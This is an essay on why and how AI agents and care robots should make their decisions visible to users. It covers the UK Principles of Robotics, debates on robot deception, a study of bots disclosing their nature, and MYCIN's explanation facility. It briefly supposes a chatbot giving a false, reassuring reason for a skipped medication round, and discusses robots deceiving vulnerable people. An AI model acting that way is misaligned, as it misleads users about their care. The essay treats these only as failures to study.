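# Transparency of AI agents to their users: the ethical case and the work it takes

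## What the user of an AI agent can and cannot see

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from the person it serves. Transparency to users means that this person can get an accurate and understandable account of what the agent is doing, why, and how reliably. Delegation makes this difficult because the user sees the agent's actions and their results, but not the goals, readings and assumptions that led to them.

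Definitions of an agent differ in strictness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it works with little oversight, breaks large goals into steps, changes things in the world through tools, and copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks. A robot that only hands out medicine would fail the last test. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from Meta, requires only that an agent perceive the world and act on it towards an objective. The wider definition is the useful one for transparency, because a simple robot can leave its user just as uninformed as a complicated one.

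### A care robot that skips a round

*Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper on robots in dementia care, lists among its predecessors the Nursebot "Pearl", which reminded older adults at set times to take their medication. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a more recent household robot, Robbie. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire, and asks, for instance, whether they want to exercise.

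Suppose a woman in a sheltered flat has a robot that brings her tablets at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. One day the robot stays on its charging dock past 2 p.m., and all she can see is that it isn't moving. She is the end user. The developer is the firm that built the robot, and the deployer is the care company that put it in her flat, set the schedule and gave her daughter a login.

The robot's internal state, meaning whatever it holds while running (its goals, readings, assumptions and current step), contains a good deal more. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) gives some idea of this by simulating a reminder robot. Timers track each medication cycle, and the resident can acknowledge or snooze a reminder. The robot detects with good accuracy whether the resident took the medicine, and if so, ends the cycle and resets the timer. An off-site care worker reviews the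 log several times a week, which is often enough to spot patterns but not to help with a tablet that is due now.

A robot like that may stay still for several different reasons. The camera may have mistaken a peppermint at half past one for the two o'clock tablet, so that the robot reset its timer. The daughter may have moved the dose to three. The doctor may have stopped the drug. Or the battery may have run low, and the robot is set to recharge before it does the medicine round. The woman should take her tablet if the camera made a mistake or the battery ran low, wait if her daughter moved the dose, and not take it if the doctor stopped the drug. If she guesses wrong, she misses a dose or takes one she should not. If the camera mistook the peppermint for the tablet, she needs to know only that the robot recorded the dose as taken at half past one, that it relied on the camera, which sometimes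 makes mistakes, and that the next round is at eight.

### Disclosure, documentation and the particular decision

People use the word "transparency" for at least three things, and an agent can have one without the others.

Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with a machine. It matters more for software that writes emails than for a robot on wheels. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and the makers of business platforms generally leave the duty to the deployer.

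Documentation, which includes user manuals and "system cards", describes the system in general. System cards are reports by AI companies on how a system was tested and what its limits are. Only four of the 30 agents had a card for the agent itself, rather than for the language model inside it (the text-trained program that does the agent's reasoning).

Exposing a particular decision means explaining why this robot stayed on its dock at two o'clock today. Ten of the 30 agents offered something close to this by providing both a detailed trace and visible reasoning text. A detailed trace is a time-ordered record of what the agent sensed, decided and did, and reasoning text is what a language model writes while working towards an answer. Six more agents showed summarised reasoning without the detailed trace. These counts describe what companies had made public by the end of 2025. Staufer and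 colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may have had features that their companies had not documented.

Even if the woman's robot came with a flawless manual and told her every morning that it was a machine, she would still not know whether to take her tablet. What follows is therefore mainly about making an agent's particular decisions visible to its user, and it discusses disclosure and documentation where they are relevant to that.

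### Four definitions, and what a user should be able to ask

The literature on robots already contained a similar split. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) compared three existing definitions of transparency and added a fourth.

The absence of deception is the oldest of these in policy. It comes from a set of UK principles which hold that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Theodorou and colleagues object that technical documentation on a website could satisfy this wording, and that the user would then have to find, read and understand it. In the paper's workshop version, *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (2016), they write that the elderly and non-specialists, the people a care robot serves, are likely to struggle with the technical terms in manuals.

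Another tradition defines transparency as reporting how reliable a system is. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who received extra feedback about an automated system's failures learned when to rely on it and when not to. This would help the woman in the flat, who might check her pill box if she knew that the camera misjudges, say, one sighting in twenty. But an error rate doesn't describe any particular afternoon, and she would still not know that a camera sighting had played a part in this one.

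A robot can also report its own unexpected behaviour. In 2006, Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds studied one that alerted its user when it detected something abnormal in its own conduct. Theodorou and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a robot will recognise its own misbehaviour, but they defend the idea in part because recognising that something has gone wrong is often easier than diagnosing it. In the peppermint example, the robot would have nothing to report, because its software registered that a dose was due, that one was given and that the timer reset.

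Their own definition drops the restriction to exceptional moments and makes transparency a permanently available mechanism for exposing decision-making. Under this definition, the end user should be able to request accurate interpretations of six things, in a form a human can understand. The right-hand column below applies their list to the peppermint case, with invented answers.

| What the user can ask for | A possible answer at two o'clock |
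|---|---|
| Capabilities | Brings tablets and gives reminders; cannot tell a small white tablet from a sweet |
| Goals | Three doses a day; keep the battery charged |
| Progress towards the goals | Two of today's three doses down as taken |
| Sensory inputs | Camera registered hand to mouth at 1.31 |
| Reliability | Wrong about one such sighting in twenty |
| Unexpected events | None |

The last row alone would mislead the woman, but the rows above it correct that impression. The list has no separate entry for reasons, so she has to infer the reason from the goals, the progress and the camera reading. That is easy here but would be much harder with an agent that weighs hundreds of considerations. Later definitions cover reasons explicitly. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of a draft technical standard, requires information that is honest, bears on the causes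 of an action or decision, and reaches people in a form meaningful to them. It also calls for users to be able to ask about situations that have not happened yet, such as asking a care robot "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" D'Oro and colleagues say an agent should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions.

### Mental models and trust

Answers like these are useful because they change the user's mental model, her working idea of how the agent behaves and why. Someone who thinks the robot counts tablets in the box will interpret its silence differently from someone who knows that it watches her hands. Calibrated trust means relying on an agent as far as its abilities warrant and no further, which requires a mental model that includes the agent's limits. Theodorou and colleagues describe failures in both directions. A patient who fears or distrusts the robot may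 refuse to use it and miss her treatment, while a patient who trusts it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. The second failure is overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output when one should have questioned it.

An experiment in *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the skipped round. Each of 176 online participants watched one of four videos in which a talking robot head reminds its user at 4 pm to take medicine that the user remembers as due at 5. In two of the videos the robot, when questioned, explained itself and cited system records that pointed to an iPad and the family's shared account. In the other two it stated the time without clarifying.

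The explanation changed what people thought had happened. Without it, 50% thought the user had most likely made the mistake, and under 5% suspected that someone else had changed the information. With it, those figures were 22% and 35%. The explanation affected people's decisions much less. Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% went with the robot. The share was 63% with the explanation and 73% without, a difference too small to rule out chance.

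Wang and colleagues interpret the 68% as overtrust. That seems a little hasty, since the scenario never makes clear which time was right, an hour's difference may have struck many viewers as harmless, and nobody had a real tablet to take. It is more worrying that 12 of the 35 people who thought someone else had changed the robot's information still followed its advice. So a better mental model does not automatically produce better-calibrated trust. Imperfect or incorrect explanations can even increase overreliance, according to earlier findings cited in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026). Winfield and colleagues also list over-confidence among the open problems for their standard.

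### The work of showing a decision

An agent can function without being transparent, so designers have to build transparency in. Winfield and colleagues write that it "does not come for free". The work involves six tasks: recording the agent's internal state, selecting what matters, translating it into the user's terms, presenting it at a pace people can follow, checking that the account is faithful, and securing the data. A developer can do one of these well and neglect another.

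A robot can explain at half past two what it did at two only if it stored the camera reading, the timer reset and any competing goal at the time. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording every change of state, the detailed actions an agent takes and every exchange with a human. That would capture the reset but not necessarily the peppermint that led to it. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, report a proposal for an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots, meant to establish how and why an accident happened. The effort recording takes depends on how the developer built the agent. A programmer can add logging for a timer and a list of goals in an afternoon. In a neural network, the internal state is the numerical activity of many simple units, which a developer can log in full without anyone being able to interpret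 it.

People want different things from the same record of an agent's work, so someone has to select what to show. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had both built and used systems of several cooperating language-model agents. One wanted developers to see all the inner workings. Another thought that developers need the detail to isolate bugs, while end users do better with summaries. Two more thought that users mainly lack a plain statement of what the system cannot do. These interviews are evidence of what builders think users need, and people who only use such systems may disagree.

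After selecting what to show a user, an agent still has to translate it into terms she understands. "Ingestion event, confidence 0.81" may be the right item to pick and still be useless to her, but she can check "the camera saw you put something in your mouth at half past one, and the robot counted it as your tablet" against her own memory. Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study that Joe Tullio and colleagues published in 2007, in which people without a technical background neither understood nor retained information about sensors, but did grasp basic concepts of machine learning. Non-technical users can evidently follow how a system reaches its conclusions, but have trouble with raw readings.

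A robot that runs on a reactive plan can be hard to follow because of its speed. A reactive plan is a set of prioritised goals with trigger conditions, which the software checks repeatedly as the situation changes. The robot may call on parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, which is too fast to read aloud, so Theodorou and colleagues used a graphical display in which parts of the plan flash as the robot uses them. They also suggest hiding detail by showing a progress bar instead of a list of actions, or one averaged entry for a whole swarm of robots. These simplifications make the account easier to follow but leave out details that might have mattered.

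An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review of the field by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), points out that explanations generated after the fact may not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Suppose the woman's robot skipped the round because of its battery, and a language model added for conversation replies that she has already had her tablet. The reply is fluent and reassuring, and she cannot tell from it that anything is wrong. Asking users whether they like an explanation will not reveal such errors. The review cites a study in which the explanations people rated as good were not the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. Somebody has to compare the explanation with the record, or remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

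Someone can steal or misuse whatever the robot records. Theodorou and colleagues warn of hackers, and of companies and governments that might build profiles of users from sensor data, though they add that a clear view of an agent's goals and actions also makes tampering easier to trace. The threat may also come from within the household. Wang and colleagues note that relatives often share access to such a robot, and that an abusive partner could secretly change the medication schedule. A record of who changed what would expose this, unless the partner could edit the record too. A robot's explanations can also leak private information when it works as designed, for example if it explains a missed heart tablet aloud while a neighbour is visiting.

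## Why openness to users became a duty: the UK Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), held a retreat on robotics. Participants from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences wrote five principles for the people who design, sell and use robots. The principles went online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) is a journal reprint with only small corrections.

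Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) that the organisers gave little guidance and required no document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing the principles. By her account, the government feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and hoped for calmer press coverage. The participants themselves also insisted that a robot is never a responsible party in law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. The councils' representatives knew that this would anger some of the researchers they funded.

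The drafters began with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws for robots to obey, but they addressed their own to people because they thought only people can be the subjects of a law. The first three principles are that robots should not be weapons, except for national security; that humans are the responsible agents and should keep robots within existing law, including privacy law; and that robots are products, which makers should design to be safe and secure. The fourth deals with deception, and the fifth is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

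### What the fourth principle covers

The UK Principles of Robotics describe robots as manufactured artefacts that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". Makers should ensure that users can tell the robot is a machine. The drafters also wrote a looser version for the general public, which forbids using an illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable people but does not mention transparency.

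Boden and colleagues' commentary is mostly about robot toys, which they welcome as a source of pleasure and even companionship for people who cannot look after a pet. They worry that once an owner is attached, a manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. They say a robot may give the impression of real intelligence, but anyone who owns or deals with it should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They found this the hardest principle to word and left open how to put it into practice, suggesting that robots might carry a visible barcode or that owners might be able to look up a robot's functions in a register.

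Bryson says the aim is to stop people from investing too much in their machines, for example by hiring a house-sitter so that their robot won't be lonely. The participants were in striking agreement that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma, together with people's eagerness to identify with them. Companies and governments could exploit the resulting confusion, for instance by blaming a robot for harm that its owners had caused.

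None of this concerns particular decisions. The barcode on the care robot would only confirm that it is a machine for handing out tablets. It would not help the woman in the flat find out why the robot skipped its two o'clock round. Transparency about decision-making came later, largely from Bryson's group at Bath, whose definition of transparency covers goals, sensor readings and progress. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) describes the group's hope for a robot butler that people could ask what it is doing. The reporting mechanism would be built into the robot's low-level code, so that its answers would have to be true, and users could adjust the amount of detail. The group was then starting to test such displays on a small robot called R5.

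The drafters did not want everything to be open. They raised the question of limits in one of the seven general messages they attached to the principles, and discussed the example of open-source robot software used by amateur hackers.

### Four arguments for the duty

At least four arguments lead to a duty of openness, and they support different amounts of it.

The argument from non-deception is closest to the principle's wording. People form false beliefs about a robot from its looks and behaviour, and some of those beliefs harm them. The makers can foresee this and could correct the beliefs by telling people what the robot is, so they ought to do so. The doubtful premise is that telling people is enough, since a person may know that a toy is a machine and still feel that it needs her. If that premise holds, a label or an opening sentence fulfils the duty. But the duty requires more when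 a robot talks about its own conduct. If the care robot gave the woman a false reason for skipping a round, it would mislead her about a decision, and no label would excuse that. The argument therefore requires makers to ensure that any explanation a robot gives is true, though it doesn't require them to offer explanations.

Autonomy, the capacity to live by one's own choices, supports a broader duty. A person is entitled to decide how she lives, but she cannot make decisions about what an agent does for her unless she knows about it, and its workings are hidden from her. So its makers owe her whatever information her choices depend on. Boden and colleagues discuss a robot that watches a vulnerable person round the clock and sends the data to a hospital. They say designers must balance the medical benefit against that person's privacy and her control over her own life, including the freedom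 to refuse treatment. A good manual would cover much of this, because she could read what the robot records and who receives the data before she accepts the robot. But the manual would not help her decide at two o'clock whether to take a tablet. Autonomy therefore requires that users can find out about an agent's particular decisions wherever they still have a choice to make about them, but it does not justify pressing explanations on someone who would rather not have them.

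The safety argument for transparency depends on calibrated trust, because people come to harm when they rely on an agent too much or too little. Seeing what the agent is doing gives them a more accurate mental model of it, which helps them judge how much to rely on it, so makers should let them see. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson warn in *What Does the Robot Think?* that people inevitably build such models, and that wrong ones lead to self-deception or harm. In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) illustrate this with a study of an American community hospital where delivery led to confusion.

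Two of the safety argument's premises are empirical and may not hold. In the experiment with the talking robot head and the disputed four o'clock dose, an explanation changed what people believed had happened but barely changed how many followed the robot. The argument supports only displays that improve how people rely on a robot, and it counts against any that make reliance worse. A manual can state how often the camera errs, but users need access to the decision to catch an error when it happens.

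Accountability is the last of the four. A robot cannot bear responsibility, so a person must be responsible for any damage it does. Makers must therefore keep information available about who was in charge and what the robot did, so that others can identify and judge that person. Boden and colleagues compare robots with cars, which have a registered keeper in the UK, and suggest a searchable online licence naming the designer and the person who acquired the robot. Bryson gives the example of a car found embedded in a house. Its owner can be traced through the number plate, and she argues that the same should hold for a robot.

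A number plate identifies only who is responsible for a robot. Establishing what went wrong takes a trace of what the robot did, particularly where a design flaw and a user's modification both contributed. An investigator could read that trace months later without the user ever seeing it. But users and owners have responsibilities too, as Boden and colleagues write, and it would be unfair to blame the woman's daughter for leaving a faulty robot in service if she had no way to notice the fault. Accountability therefore supports openness to users to the extent that other people intend to hold them responsible.

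### A means to other ends, or something owed to a person

In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen observe that researchers on explainable AI have mostly asked what explanations are and how to build them, and much less often why anyone should have them. Philosophers who do ask why disagree about what kind of value transparency has.

Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, deny that it is an ethical principle at all. They call it a "pro-ethical condition", meaning something that can help or hinder other principles and is often neutral in itself. An operating system that announces new email is disclosing information, and nothing moral hangs on it. (They also point out that in computer science "transparent" usually means the reverse, a process the user never notices.)

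Disclosure matters ethically because it affects two kinds of principle. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent depend on information. Ford's recall of 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001, for example, could protect drivers only if they heard about it. Privacy, anonymity and copyright limit who may have information and what they may do with it. Opening medical records may help life-saving research but also expose patients to fraud. Turilli and Floridi add that false, partial or excessive information can damage the principles that disclosure should serve. They therefore reject both full disclosure and complete secrecy as policies and recommend judging case by case.

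They make one demand that bears directly on agents, that an organisation disclose how it produced a piece of information as well as the information itself, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the result is accurate or fair. If the woman sees "Dose recorded at 1.31", for example, also telling her that a camera inferred the dose from a hand moving to a mouth would let her doubt it.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) starts from the people affected by a decision. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain its results. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do and sets three tests for a proposed right. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose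 only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, adjusting one's conduct to them, and contesting mistakes. *The Right to Explanation* uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Behm had bipolar disorder, and several employers rejected him after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and without the reasons behind their scores they would not know that they had anything to contest.

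Vredenburgh limits what decision-makers owe so that the burden on them stays tolerable. They must state the general rules and the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people, much as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system. They usually don't have to reconstruct how an individual case was decided. The Australian government, for example, sent people mistaken debt notices after estimating their fortnightly income by spreading a year's earnings evenly. Once claimants with seasonal work knew the method, they could challenge the notices without a record of their own calculation.

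The medicine robot fits this scheme awkwardly. If the woman knew the rule that a camera sighting counts as a dose, she might well think of the peppermint. But a low battery, a changed schedule and a cancelled prescription would look the same to her, and only a record of that afternoon could show which had occurred. Vredenburgh also applies the right to powerful institutions that people cannot avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. It probably would not cover a robot the woman had bought for herself, but it might cover one that a public authority imposed as a condition of her care.

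Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanations. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), they accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Their objection has some force against Vredenburgh's title but less against the detailed proposal, which already varies with the stakes and exempts trivial decisions.

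Vredenburgh also values explanations for what people can do with them, so the two positions overlap. But if transparency is only a condition for other goods, the organisation decides what to disclose, whereas a right to transparency lets the affected person demand an explanation that the organisation must give. A right seems better for decisions about someone's own medicine, because the organisation that would otherwise decide what to disclose may be the one at fault.

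### Disputes over deception

Tony Prescott and Michael Szollosy organised a symposium for the principles' fifth anniversary in 2016, and a special issue of the journal *Connection Science* followed in 2017. The issue included work on transparency by Theodorou and colleagues, as well as papers by several critics of the fourth principle.

Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, splits the principle into a claim about deceptive design and a claim about machine nature, and finds both flawed because the drafters never defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". A designer who wanted to comply would have trouble knowing what to do. Bryson partly answers the objection about machine nature by arguing that somebody made the robot, whatever else it may turn out to be, and that this authorship is a fundamental part of what it is. If AI one day changed what it means to be a machine, makers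 could satisfy the principle by communicating the changed nature. "Vulnerable" is harder to defend. The word makes sense for emotional attachment, where young children and people with dementia run special risks, but even a healthy engineer could not have told why the robot stayed on its dock.

Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, find the principles hard to interpret, and sometimes in conflict, when a care robot is meant to support its user's autonomy. They also take a narrow view of deception, which Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) describe and oppose in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* On this view, deception is the intentional creation of a false belief, and a robot's design deceives only if it leads people to take the robot for a real human or animal. Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm older people, would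 not count as deceptive, because it can comfort someone who knows it isn't a seal, and its makers never meant to persuade anyone that it was. Sorell and Draper think deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that whether a robot deceives someone depends on what that person comes to believe, whatever its makers intended. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer made it as a children's toy. The viceroy butterfly's markings mislead birds into avoiding it, although nobody intended them to. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives if it gives someone the impression that it loves or understands them.

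This wide definition makes deception very common, and Sharkey and Sharkey accept that much of it is harmless. People at a robot show, for example, can enjoy the illusion as they would a magic trick. Sharkey and Sharkey judge each case by its likely effects. One kind of harm comes from believing that a robot cares, which can lead a lonely person to neglect human company or tell secrets to a device that passes them on. Another comes from believing that a robot understands, which can lead people to give it work it cannot do, such as watching a child when it cannot tell whether the child is picking up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster. Makers bear some of the blame if they should have foreseen the harm.

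The Sharkeys' view is the better basis for a duty to inform. A false belief does the same damage to the user whether or not anyone intended it, and a duty that applied only to deliberate deception would miss most cases. Their test is hard to apply, though, because there is little evidence of harm. They admit that the risks to children are speculative, since no ethics board would allow the decisive experiment. Van Maris, Studley and colleagues ran a long-term study of whether a social robot's artificial emotions deceived healthy older adults or made them attached to it, and concluded that adequate tools for measuring the ethical impact do not yet exist.

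The Sharkeys also doubt Matthias Scheutz's suggestion that the law should require robots to continually remind users that they are machines without emotions. They argue that reminders may not prevent attachment and may spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet. They would rather require manufacturers to show in advance that a robot for sensitive uses does no psychological harm, as drug companies must for medicines. If they are right about reminders, a label would not meet even the non-deception argument, which had seemed the easiest to meet.

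The lawyer Lilian Edwards, another drafter of the principles, later co-wrote *I spy, with my little sensor* (Schafer and Edwards, 2017). The paper treats misleading vulnerable people about what a robot is as a serious matter, but separates it from other ways a design can mislead, and discusses "transparency by design" as a response. A robot that appears to see only what is in front of its face while recording the whole room would mislead in one of these other ways.

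### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

A human carer who skipped the two o'clock round would say "I thought you'd already had it", and most people would accept that, even though she could not report the activity of her neurons. Offices are often as opaque as software, so a critic may fairly ask why an agent should have to show more than a person does.

Vredenburgh replies that the right to explanation covers human officials as much as algorithms. Kafka's *The Trial*, for example, is about a bureaucracy. But she says the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter, partly because software can produce some explanations easily. This is true of a short list of rules, but much less certain for a large neural network.

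Hunter (2016), in *Information Hiding*, separates two questions that the charge conflates. The first is whether a particular act of concealment is justified. Suppose Winston Churchill has rightly decided, for the sake of the war, not to warn a city of an air raid, and an assistant conceals from him that his mother is there. If the consequences justified the concealment, they still justify it if the assistant is an android. The second question is whether anyone should build machines that can conceal things. Hunter points out that a typical user could not tell whether a machine was hiding something for a malicious owner or had failed to find the answer.

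The carer was in the room, she can apologise, and her employer can discipline her. But the people responsible for the robot's mistake were elsewhere and may not know that it happened. A programming error can also recur in every flat where the company has placed the same model. These are reasons to expect a fuller record from the robot than from the carer, but not to demand every detail of its computation, which wouldn't help the woman.

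### When openness makes an agent less useful

Some roboticists object that their machines work only if people are partly deceived. A companion robot, for example, might relieve depression by making its owner feel less lonely. Bryson regards this as a question for experiment. Someone would have to show that a robot cannot engage people's emotions without deceiving them. Bryson thinks this unlikely, because people become so attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly have no mind. The deception would need to be weighed against the benefit only if it were shown to be necessary.

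Wortham and Theodorou favour transparency, but they develop this worry further than Bryson does. The designer and the user of an industrial robot share a goal, and seeing how the machine works helps them both. But a care robot may both keep a patient company and let staff covertly monitor the patient's health, and transparency could make it less useful in both roles.

Wortham and Theodorou explain the first effect by suggesting that people value a companion because it seems to have wants of its own and to have chosen them. Once people see that the robot has no such wants, its attention may stop meaning anything to them. Wortham and Theodorou call this "merely hypothesis" and give the counterexample of television, which keeps people company although everyone knows it has no mind. The loss of covert monitoring is a different kind of drawback. If a robot's usefulness depends on the patient not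 knowing that it is watching, the autonomy argument applies fully, and inconvenience to the staff is hardly a reason against telling her.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known measurement of such a drawback of transparency. Google Duplex, a telephone assistant, had booked restaurant tables in a human-sounding voice, complete with "um" and "ah". Critics called it deceitful and wanted such machines to announce themselves. The researchers asked what would be lost if the machines did so.

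The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Half of the participants played with a human and half with a bot, a learning algorithm called S++. In each group, some participants received true information about their partner and others received false information.

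| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 | 180 |
| Bot | 160 | 188 |

Whatever they had been told about their partner, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans overall. The bots did better because they kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined over the rounds. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This belief had no reliable effect in the first round, but it did by the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that players tend to do better if they treat a bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

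Prejudice against bots explains the early gap, but perhaps not all of the later one. S++ lowers its expectations when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Bots that had disclosed that they were bots met more defection and lowered their expectations further, so their own play may have helped keep cooperation down.

The experiment also tested only the effect of disclosing what the partner was. No participant saw why the bot had made a move, and an explanation such as "I defected because you did" might have raised or lowered cooperation. The result is therefore evidence only against labels, and only in the kind of game tested.

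Later studies suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on the situation. In the 2025 experiment with the talking head, most people believed an obvious robot over the user's memory. That experiment involved advice about medicine rather than a contest over money, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it shows that people can trust an openly mechanical agent too much. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues in which people's acceptance of robot deception varied with the lie. The participants judged short written scenarios, and Rosero notes that experiments with real or simulated robots would reveal more about how people react.

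Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to a bot passing as human at the time, because asking permission would reveal that it is a bot. Even if people would accept the concealment because it makes the bot more useful, society would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, though they concede that opaque bots are ethically more difficult. Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped for a default "right to know" in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

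Consent is much less of a problem for an agent's decisions. A user can know she is dealing with a machine, choose to see only a short summary of what it does, and ask for the rest if it fails to leave its dock.

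## Medical expert systems that could recite rules but not justify them

A user who asks an agent for its reasons can learn only what its makers put into it. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, shows how much an agent's makers can leave out. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN questioned its user, a doctor, about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord), worked out which organisms might be responsible, and recommended drugs.

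### How "why" and "how" worked

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one in both computer code and English. Under this rule, if an organism is round and tests negative on a laboratory dye test, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

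The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried each rule that drew conclusions about identity. Each condition in a rule then became a new goal with its own rules to try, and for some goals the program asked the doctor a question. It recorded every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it had tried for that goal and the reason any rule had failed.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to move up its tree of rules and HOW to move back down. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN lists three facts already established about the organism, such as its rod shape, and then gives the rule it is using, which says that if the infection began outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to a certain family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule that uses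 the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also ask HOW the program established any of the three facts. For one of them MYCIN cites another rule, and for the dye test result it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

The programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the system could translate new rules into English without anyone writing the replies by hand. The replies were also faithful to the system's reasoning, because they came from the same rules that had produced the question.

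### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the project in January 1975 and soon got stuck on a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

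MYCIN's rule about tetracycline depended on the patient's age because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program contained no record of this reason, so a user could not have found it even by reading every rule and a log of every step in the consultation. When a user asked WHY, MYCIN looked up the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal that this rule served. It could therefore recite the tetracycline rule and report that it applied to a patient of this age, but it could not justify having the rule.

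The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. Clancey imagines a young patient whose infection may be fatal. Tetracycline will not kill the child, so a doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth may decide to break it. Without knowing the reason, the doctor could not weigh the harm of breaking the rule against the danger of the infection. Wallis and Shortliffe point out a similar gap in MYCIN's rule for combining the drug carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule does not mention that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

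Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. This was not due to carelessness. The steps between "under eight" and "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient, so neither an experienced doctor nor the program needed to go through them each time.

Supplying the reasons is also harder than it looks. For a rule concluding that a male patient is not pregnant, it is enough to say that this is a fact about the world. But an explanation based on cause and effect has no natural stopping point, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads from teeth to bones to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already accept, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth.

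An explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a good memory aid. It would be a poor guide for a doctor deciding whether to make an exception to the rule, because the doctor needs to know the rule's actual basis.

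### NEOMYCIN and the hidden plan of diagnosis

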